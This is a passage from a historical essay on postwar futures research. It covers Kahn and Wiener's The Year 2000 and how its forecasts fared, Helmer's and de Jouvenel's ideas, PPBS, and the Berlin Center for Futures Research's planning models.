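Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute with two partners at Croton-on-Hudson, near New York. At first the institute mainly did policy research for the Pentagon. From 1962 he was in touch with the sociologist Daniel Bell through Futuribles, Bertrand de Jouvenel's project on possible futures, and in 1964 Bell invited him to a Futuribles conference at Yale. By the mid-1960s Kahn was writing about "alternative futures".

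Seefried thinks the Futuribles circle prompted this change. The circle plausibly gave Kahn the phrase, and perhaps led him to move from wars to whole societies. But it can hardly have introduced him to the idea that more than one future was possible, because he had been comparing many possible wars for years, and Hitch had told RAND's audiences in 1955 to plan for several futures.

Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener wrote a long paper for the Commission on the Year 2000, which Bell chaired, and published it as a book, *The Year 2000*, in 1967. A shorter version appeared the same year in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus* made up of the commission's work. *The Year 2000* made Kahn the best-known futurist in America, and journalists called him the high priest of futurology. He thought "futurology" an "ugly word, smacking of pseudoscience", but by 1972 he had accepted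 it.

### How The Year 2000 works

Kahn and Wiener started from what they called the "multifold trend", a list of thirteen tendencies they expected to last until at least 2000. It included the growth of scientific knowledge, industrialisation, affluence, population growth, urbanisation, literacy, and the capacity for mass destruction.

The first item on Kahn and Wiener's list was an "increasingly Sensate" culture, a term they took from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin for a worldly, empirical and pleasure-seeking society. They thought the West might be entering a "Late Sensate" stage, which they called "depraved", "vulgar" and "nihilistic", among other things. Seefried sees a conservative cultural pessimism here, probably aimed at the student movement. Kahn and Wiener said they used such concepts only as metaphors to suggest possibilities, but their adjectives support her reading.

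Kahn and Wiener then divided the century into periods of 33 years and asked what a forecaster would have expected at the start of each. In 1900 he would have seen a confident, Western-dominated world with parliamentary government on the rise. By 1933 there had been a world war, the fall of five dynasties, the Russian Revolution and the Great Depression. They candidly admitted that probably no individual or research group would have predicted most of these events, or most of those that followed up to 1966. This implies that their own method would have failed in both periods.

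Finally, they made a "surprise-free" projection of figures such as population and output by continuing current trends with some adjustments. Continuing population growth unchanged, for example, gave 7.2 billion people in 2000, but they expected growth to slow and chose 6.4 billion. They described a "standard world" around this projection, their "least improbable" future, and eight variations in three groups. In the first group, countries cooperate more and control their weapons. The second is almost as peaceful but has little arms control or coordination, and the third is more violent but has no major war between the great powers.

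Kahn and Wiener did not expect the standard world to come true. They wrote that no particular course of events seemed much more likely than another, so forecasters had to "make them up" to some extent. They also said it would be very surprising if 33 years passed without many surprises. Their projection was a baseline that sceptical readers could use to work out where they disagreed.

### Growth, population and the Soviet Union

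Economic projections over 33 years are very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Growth at a rate *g* for *t* years multiplies output by (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>, so over 33 years, growth of 3 per cent multiplies output by about 2.7 and growth of 5 per cent by about 5. An error of two percentage points can therefore nearly double or nearly halve the projected output.

The United States produced 692 billion dollars' worth of goods and services in 1965. Kahn and Wiener thought output in 2000 could be anywhere from under 1,500 billion to nearly 4,000 billion in the same dollars, or growth of roughly 2.2 to 5.1 per cent a year. The economy actually grew by about 3.3 per cent a year, which gives a little over 2,100 billion. That was within their range, but their "best estimate" was close to the top of it and so was far too high.

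They did much better on population, as these figures in millions show.

| | Projection for 2000 | Actual figure, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| World | 6,400 | 6,100 |
| China | 1,300 | 1,265 |
| India | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Soviet Union | 350 | 290, in fifteen separate states |
| United States | 320 | 282 |
| Indonesia | 220 | 214 |
| Brazil | 200 | 175 |
| Japan | 120 | 127 |

Population is easier to project than economic output because many of the people who will be alive in 33 years have already been born, and birth rates usually change slowly. Even so, Kahn and Wiener's world total was much closer to the actual figure than the 5.1 billion projected by RAND's Delphi panel.

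Kahn and Wiener's largest political error concerned the Soviet Union. They expected it to have the second-largest output in 2000, after the United States, and listed it as "early postindustrial", meaning rich enough for most people to work in services. They also assumed that the older nations, in which they included the Soviet Union, would have few, minor border changes, and that the two superpowers would help keep the world stable by intervening "judiciously". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in 2000 Russia, with about 147 million people, had a smaller economy than the Netherlands at market exchange rates.

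Two of the eight variations included an "eroded Communist movement", so Kahn and Wiener considered that communism might weaken. But they didn't connect this with the end of the Soviet state.

### The hundred innovations

The list of a hundred technical innovations is the easiest part of *The Year 2000* to check against what happened. Kahn and Wiener thought most people would regard the first 25 as progress, and they called the next 25 controversial. They included the other 50 because they found them interesting and wanted to show how easy it was to compile such a list.

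In the same issue of Daedalus, the political scientist Fred Iklé complained that many writings on the future were collections of random predictions, intriguing but useless for deciding what to do. He did not name Kahn and Wiener, but much of their list fits the description.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate each of 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000*. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, eight judges worked independently and used a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, the threshold for accuracy. The best-rated included cheap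 worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst-rated.

A score of 45 per cent is poor because Kahn and Wiener presented the items as likely. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that gave these innovations "a great likelihood". Muehlhauser rejects the milder reading, that "great likelihood" meant only 65 to 90 per cent, because of a second list in the book. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 5 to 1 in favour, or 83 per cent, so the first hundred items must have been likelier than that. The version of the list in *Toward the Year 2000* supports his reading, since it introduces the hundred as areas where innovation "will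 almost certainly occur".

Kahn and Wiener were therefore badly overconfident, but their forecasting skill is hard to judge. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items, so there is nothing to compare the 45 per cent with. Many items were also vague. "New techniques in adult education" was almost certain to come true, and the judges disagreed widely about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

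Albright reports that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no more than 50 per cent were correct in any other field. Kahn and Wiener expected home computers that could communicate with the outside world, and "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". They also expected computers to help with translation and medical diagnosis and to serve to some degree as a "general intellectual collaborator", a role computers did not fill until the 2020s.

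They were also right about computing power. According to Seefried, they expected computers to become a million times more powerful. The fastest machine of 1967 did about three million calculations a second and the fastest of 2000 did several trillion, so the actual increase was a little over a millionfold. Engineers had to double computing power about every twenty months for 33 years to achieve this. Few other trends in the book were so steady, and Albright suggests that falling costs sustained this one by letting more people contribute innovations.

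In most other fields, the trends themselves slowed down. The economist John Kay argued in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be* (1998) that anyone who in 1966 had projected past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than occurred. Some innovations, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible, but Kay thought customers did not want them. A forecaster who considers only what engineers will be able to build will miss such lack of demand.

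### What excluding surprises can excuse

Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection explicitly excluded revolution and civil strife in the older nations, along with war, famine, depression and several other disasters. It described what would happen if none of these occurred, so the Soviet collapse in 1991 doesn't show that it was wrong.

But the exclusions cover so much, including "economic stagnation", that the economic projections can hardly be tested. By Western estimates, Soviet growth fell from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 2 per cent by the early 1980s, well before the state broke up. A study of trends ought to consider such a gradual change, yet Kahn and Wiener could call it a surprise. The exclusions do not excuse most of the failed predictions about innovations, because those would have failed even without a war or a revolution.

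Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a surprise. Kahn and Wiener listed Chinese growth of 10 per cent a year as a surprise but included continued Soviet growth in their standard world. China went on to grow at nearly that rate from 1978 to 2000. Their choice of surprises reflected what well-informed Americans took for granted in 1967, and is a good example of what Seefried calls a thought style.

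Kahn had a different test for forecasts. He told Bell's commission that RAND's predictions "may have been wrong", but that the people who made them had thought of all the objections and outsiders almost never surprised them with a new one. This is a sensible way to catch errors of reasoning, but it works less well when critics share the forecaster's assumptions, as when most American experts assumed that the Soviet Union would survive.

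The standard world also fits poorly with Kahn's earlier advice. At RAND he had urged analysts to study improbable situations if they would be important enough, but most variations in *The Year 2000* stayed close to the surprise-free projection. Later futurists worried that readers would take such a projection as a prediction and act on it, and some began to write sets of scenarios without a business-as-usual case. Kahn's Hudson Institute kept the baseline. Its *Hudson Standard World #1*, which covers 1975 to 2000, is still largely surprise-free, but it is the first of ten alternative projections and has a section on important surprises and turning points.

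## How forecasting became a claim to steer society

By the end of the 1950s, RAND's staff had several forecasting methods, which they used mainly to plan wars and military budgets. According to Seefried's *Zukünfte* (2015), nobody in the American think tanks spoke of a separate field of research on the future until about 1960, when the think tanks' methods began to mix with European ideas. This exchange happened mostly through Bertrand de Jouvenel and two organisations that backed him, the Congress for Cultural Freedom and the Ford Foundation.

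### De Jouvenel's possible futures

The Congress for Cultural Freedom was a Paris-based network of anti-communist intellectuals, many of them liberals or moderate socialists. The Ford Foundation and, secretly, the CIA paid for much of its work. In the mid-1950s its members became more interested in how modern industrial societies work. Raymond Aron and Daniel Bell argued that the old ideologies had lost their force and that a welfare state could combine freedom with planning.

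De Jouvenel was a leading member of a French fascist party in the 1930s, but left it in 1938 and later joined the Resistance. After the war he returned to liberalism. The fall of the Fourth Republic in 1958 convinced him that Western democracy was less stable than people had assumed. Late that year, at a Congress seminar on Rhodes, he argued that social scientists should study the future. The proposal interested Waldemar Nielsen of the Ford Foundation, which wanted to know whether democracy would last in Europe and in the new states of Asia and Africa. The foundation gave de Jouvenel $15,000 in 1961 and half a million dollars from 1962. He called his project Futuribles, from the French words for "future" and "possible".

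In *The Art of Conjecture* (1964), de Jouvenel argued that nobody can know the future, because it depends on decisions people have yet to make. Forecasters can only work out which futures might follow from the present, judge which are likely, and look for ways to bring the likely future closer to a desirable one. He thought they should do this early, while there is still a choice. He distrusted computer models of society because every model leaves something out, and he thought some social scientists treated formulas as magic recipes. He proposed a "surmising forum", in which experts from many fields would present their forecasts to the government. Seefried thinks he cared most about the forum's effect on the public, since political decisions affect every citizen.

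The Ford Foundation found the project unfocused and brought in Bell as an adviser in 1962. Bell arranged an American tour for de Jouvenel that autumn, including talks with RAND's Albert Wohlstetter, and in 1964 he organised a conference at Yale on the surmising forum, which Helmer and Kahn attended. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann was doubtful about the project, while Helmer asked detailed questions about method. Bell later complained to the foundation that de Jouvenel "lacks a 'futurible' for himself", and in 1966 the foundation decided not to renew the grant.

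### Helmer's step from estimating to manipulating

Helmer visited de Jouvenel in Paris in 1963 and was, in his own words, "so impressed with the points of view". At a Futuribles conference in Paris in 1965 he presented "social technology", a new discipline that would apply simulation and the Delphi technique to social and political questions and secure "some measure of control over the future of our society". In 1966 he began to call it "futures research", though he still wrote of "social technology" in March 1967. Seefried traces the plural "futures" to de Jouvenel and suggests that Helmer dropped the older name because it sounded technocratic.

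Seefried's case for de Jouvenel's influence is stronger for Helmer than for Kahn, because the visits, the letters and the change of vocabulary all fit together. But it explains only where Helmer got the idea of many possible futures. He added the idea of control himself. He called "prediction and control of our environment" the ultimate goal of all science, and he can hardly have learned that from de Jouvenel, who denied that a science of the future was possible.

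At the start of his 1967 paper, Helmer wrote that people no longer saw the future as unique and inevitable. They saw many possible futures, with probabilities that could be "estimated and, to some extent, manipulated", and proper planning could have considerable influence on them. He gave no example of a probability that planners had changed. People can estimate a probability without being able to change it, as weather forecasters do with the chance of rain.

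The gap remains even when a forecaster knows which things are correlated. Suppose he studies a hundred towns, half rich and half poor. High unemployment will hit 10 per cent of the rich towns and 50 per cent of the poor ones, whether or not they have a retraining centre. But rich towns can more easily afford a centre, so 40 of them have one, compared with 10 of the poor towns.

| | Rich towns | Poor towns | Towns with high unemployment |
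|---|---|---|---|
| With a retraining centre | 40 | 10 | 4 + 5 = 9 of 50, or 18 per cent |
| Without one | 10 | 40 | 1 + 20 = 21 of 50, or 42 per cent |

The forecaster can correctly say that a town with a centre has an 18 per cent risk and a town without one has a 42 per cent risk. But a government that builds centres everywhere because of these figures will waste its money.

Helmer's partial answer was "pseudo-experimentation", in which planners would first try out a policy in a simulation and then apply the results to the real world, to the extent that the simulation was accurate. This at least addresses the right question, what would happen if somebody acted, whereas the Delphi panels of 1964 had mostly been asked when something would happen. But whoever models the hundred towns has to assume what a retraining centre does to unemployment, and the results will reflect that assumption.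 Claiming to influence the future therefore requires knowledge of causes, which neither Delphi nor simulation provides by itself.

Helmer said even less about who should choose between the possible futures. He noted that a policy's benefits can almost never be measured unambiguously, and that its social costs may be just as hard to measure. He proposed relying on a consensus of experts. In one experiment, several panels divided a fixed budget among a list of educational innovations, using their own intuitive estimates of costs and benefits. Experts may well know what a new teaching method costs and how much pupils learn from it, but whether a school should spend more on science or on music depends on what people want from schools. An expert's opinion on that counts for no more than a parent's. De Jouvenel had left the choice between possible futures to politicians and the public.

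The Cold War and the computer help explain Helmer's confidence. He wrote that long-range planning had until recently had a bad name in capitalist countries because people associated it with socialism, but he thought the West now needed "unsurpassed" planning to prevail against the Communist bloc. He also expected computers to do for the social sciences what they had done for the physics behind the atomic bomb. The comparison was poor because the physicists had well-tested laws to put into their calculations, while Helmer's own case for expert judgement started from the lack of such laws in the social sciences.

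In 1968 Helmer left RAND and founded the Institute for the Future with others including Theodore Gordon, his partner in the 1964 Delphi study. The institute was meant to combine forecasting with discussion of which futures people wanted, an idea Helmer took from the surmising forum. Unlike RAND, it refused military work and promised to publish all its results. Bell and Kahn joined its board. But Seefried reports that its main aim soon became building a large computer system to forecast and control the long-term effects of economic and technological change.

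### The routes into government

RAND's methods entered government most directly through the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), a way of drawing up budgets. Charles Hitch, the RAND economist who had warned about piling up guesses, introduced it at the Pentagon after he became its comptroller in 1961. Earlier budgets had shown what each service spent on things such as pay and equipment. PPBS grouped spending by purpose, so the Air Force's long-range bombers appeared beside the Navy's missile submarines because both were meant to deter a Soviet attack. Officials could then compare what each would cost over several years and what it would add to deterrence. RAND had made the same kind of comparison in its search for the "preferred" bomber, and PPBS extended it to the whole defence budget.

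PPBS began to spread through the US government before 1968, the year from which Seefried says all agencies used it. In August 1965 President Johnson told the civilian departments to adopt it, and in March 1967 Helmer described them as already "undergoing a thorough reorganization" of their planning as a result. Johnson's order came before the Institute for the Future existed and before Helmer had renamed his discipline. Futures research did not bring PPBS into the civilian departments, but Helmer cited their reorganisation as evidence that the government's attitude to planning had changed.

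The Pentagon was an unusually easy case, though, because bombers and submarines served the same purpose and so could be compared. A government choosing between hospitals and schools must first decide how much each purpose is worth, which it cannot learn from a budget table. Nixon's budget office dropped the requirement for civilian departments in 1971.

Bell's Commission on the Year 2000 was a much less direct route. Seefried dates the start of its work to 1966 in her German book and its founding to 1964 in the English edition. Its published proceedings begin with a working session in October 1965, so the German date is slightly late and the English one may refer to the planning stage. The commission belonged to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, and was funded by the Carnegie foundation. Its 38 members had no official powers. They were to work out the later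 consequences of present decisions and prepare alternatives before problems became urgent.

Bell described this task as "anticipating, not predicting the future". He thought forecasters could not foresee "point events", single events that change the course of history, and that no model could capture the consequences of individual decisions. He also feared that rational planning could become mechanical and reduce people's choices, when the purpose of forecasting was to widen them. As early as 1962 he had asked what would happen to people without access to the new technical knowledge, and he expected black Americans to suffer most.

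Bell believed that slow changes in large institutions, such as the education system or the mix of occupations, could be forecast in outline. His best-known forecast was a service-based "post-industrial society" led by universities and research institutes. Seefried regards this as a political programme more than a forecast. Bell announced it in 1962, years before he described a method that led to it, and it gave intellectuals like him an important role. The timing is a good reason for suspicion, but a forecast can be right whatever its author hoped for, and employment did keep shifting towards services. The claim that universities and research institutes would lead is more doubtful. Kahn, who also expected a post-industrial society, joked that only professors believed academic knowledge would become so much more important.

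### The Berlin Center for Futures Research

The American evidence shows how the claim to steer society arose, but little of what happened when futurists tried to act on it. Seefried examines this in West Germany, where she finds that futurists raised politicians' expectations and often could not meet them. Many West Germans had disliked planning in the 1950s because it reminded them of East Germany, but by the late 1960s, after years of economic growth, politicians of several parties saw it as modern and rational. Willy Brandt's government, which took office in 1969, expanded the Chancellery's planning staff into a department meant to look five to fifteen years ahead.

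The Berlin Center for Futures Research, which opened in 1968, offered to help. Its chief executive, Heinz Hermann Koelle, was an aerospace engineer who had worked for NASA. The Center assumed its methods would suit almost any subject, and proposed models for budgets, traffic, population and much else.

The brochure announcing the Center closely followed Helmer's paper. It said that people were giving up the "fatalistic notion" that the future was unforeseeable and inevitable, and that they could shape many possible futures. Seefried attributes this passage in her notes to Robert Jungk, whom she otherwise presents as an advocate of public participation in planning. Jungk and Koelle evidently disagreed about who should shape the future, though both believed people could.

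The Center's city model, BESI (short for "Berlin Simulation Model"), was an attempt to build something like a thermostat for West Berlin. Koelle and seven other academics planned it in these steps:

1. Divide the condition of the city into sectors, and these into smaller components.
2. Choose indicators that measure each component.
3. Have the politicians set a target for each indicator, a date for reaching it, and limits it should not cross. The governing mayor's policy statement, broken down into variables, could supply some of the aims.
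4. Feed in current data, and give a warning when an indicator is about to cross a limit.
5. Simulate what a planned decision would do to the indicators.

The third step was the hardest. A programmer can enter a mayor's promise of 10,000 new flats a year as a number, but if the mayor promises a more humane city, somebody has to decide what to count, and that person is then making policy. Koelle thought that capturing the city's condition thoroughly was "primarily a question of applied effort". The model never got beyond its pilot phase, because the federal project group for administrative reform and the Berlin government withdrew their money in stages between 1972 and 1974.

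The federal project, PLABUND, received two million marks to improve planning in the ministries. The sociologist Helmut Klages led the work on its core, an information system called EIPE. His team wanted to find out how officials prepared decisions, how much freedom they had in doing so, and how to bring their work into line with the government's policy. Two political scientists, a sociologist and an economist worked in four ministries for three months as assistant administrators. They were to observe their colleagues while others interviewed them, and the team would then sort the results into categories for the planned system.

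The officials soon resisted. They complained that the researchers knew little about administration, and they feared losing some of their freedom to decide. Most were lawyers and found the Center's cybernetic vocabulary hard to follow. Even Adolf Theis, the Chancellery official who had earlier praised the Center's expertise as unique in West Germany, criticised its texts as unintelligible. The Center replied that the administration was shutting itself off from outside knowledge. The project group turned to a study by the consultancy McKinsey, whose approach it considered more pragmatic.

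Seefried concludes that the Center overestimated what models could do and wrongly assumed that political decisions could be fully captured in numbers. That is probably right, but the two projects are weaker evidence for it than they seem. BESI ended before anyone could compare its results with what happened in Berlin, and EIPE studied office work and was not designed to forecast anything. The planning department was also in trouble because the ministries resented it, the finance minister Helmut Schmidt opposed its plans, and money for reforms was already short in 1971, two years before the oil crisis. A better model might well have failed for the same reasons. The projects do show that steering by model requires politicians to state their goals in figures and officials to let outsiders examine how they decide, and neither group had much reason to agree.

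A second West German study had more success with politicians. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker led a group that simulated a nuclear war on West German territory, estimating the deaths and damage zone by zone. West Germany could not defend itself in any of the scenarios. This result supported the policy of détente that Brandt and his adviser Egon Bahr were already pursuing. Seefried admits that, given its design, the study unsurprisingly confirmed Weizsäcker's views. The study's reception suggests that governments listen more readily to forecasts that support what they already want to do.

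By 1975 the Center had become more modest. Its new deputy chairman, the sociologist Rainer Mackensen, wrote that futures research should help prepare political decisions by asking which developments were possible, how they measured up against different goals, and how far public decisions could influence them. He considered improving many people's lives more important than an "impressive demonstration of technical capacity". Helmer had conflated these three questions in 1967. Mackensen investigated influence over the future case by case, and he allowed for several goals without saying that experts should choose among them.

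### Other histories of the field

The Swedish historian Jenny Andersson published a rival account, *The Future of the World*, in 2018. In Seefried's summary, Andersson sees one fundamental conflict, between people who wanted to control the future to preserve the existing order and people who saw it as a product of human imagination. Seefried says some of this echoes her own 2015 German book, but Seefried divides the field into three approaches.

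Andersson's simpler division suits the question of steering better, because it is based on what people wanted forecasts for, whereas Seefried's approaches also depend on how they thought the future could be known. But Helmer and de Jouvenel are both hard to place in Andersson's division. Helmer borrowed de Jouvenel's idea of open futures but wanted to control them, and de Jouvenel defended free choice with money from a foundation that wanted to stabilise Western democracies. Seefried's account of how individuals borrowed from each other explains both men better.

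The historians also disagree about whether futures studies was a social science. Kaya Tolon's essay *Futures Studies* (2012), whose subtitle calls the field a new social science, traces it to Cold War strategic thinking. Seefried cites Tolon and Andersson when she rejects the view that the field was "exclusively a project of the social sciences". She points to cybernetics and systems analysis, which relied on expertise from the natural sciences.

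Helmer's descriptions support her on the methods. He called futures research "a branch of Operations Research", and in 1967 he wanted to rescue the social sciences with techniques developed elsewhere. But he wanted to use those techniques on social questions, Bell was a sociologist, and de Jouvenel wanted the social and human sciences to lead his forum. Tolon's label therefore fits the subject matter well, and a field can be a social science without being exclusively one. The dispute still helps to explain the confidence of men like Koelle. An engineer who had worked on rockets was used to systems with known laws and an agreed target, and he expected a city to be similar.

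Seefried notes that restricted access to archives makes the American think tanks difficult to study, and the archives she lists in the English edition do not include RAND's. She did use the Ford Foundation's records and de Jouvenel's papers, so she can follow the exchange closely through the letters of the people who paid for and organised it. For RAND itself, she depends mainly on published reports, later recollections and other historians. If Helmer and his colleagues were already discussing a general science of the future among themselves in the 1950s, the evidence would probably be in files she did not see. Her central argument may therefore overstate the importance of Paris.
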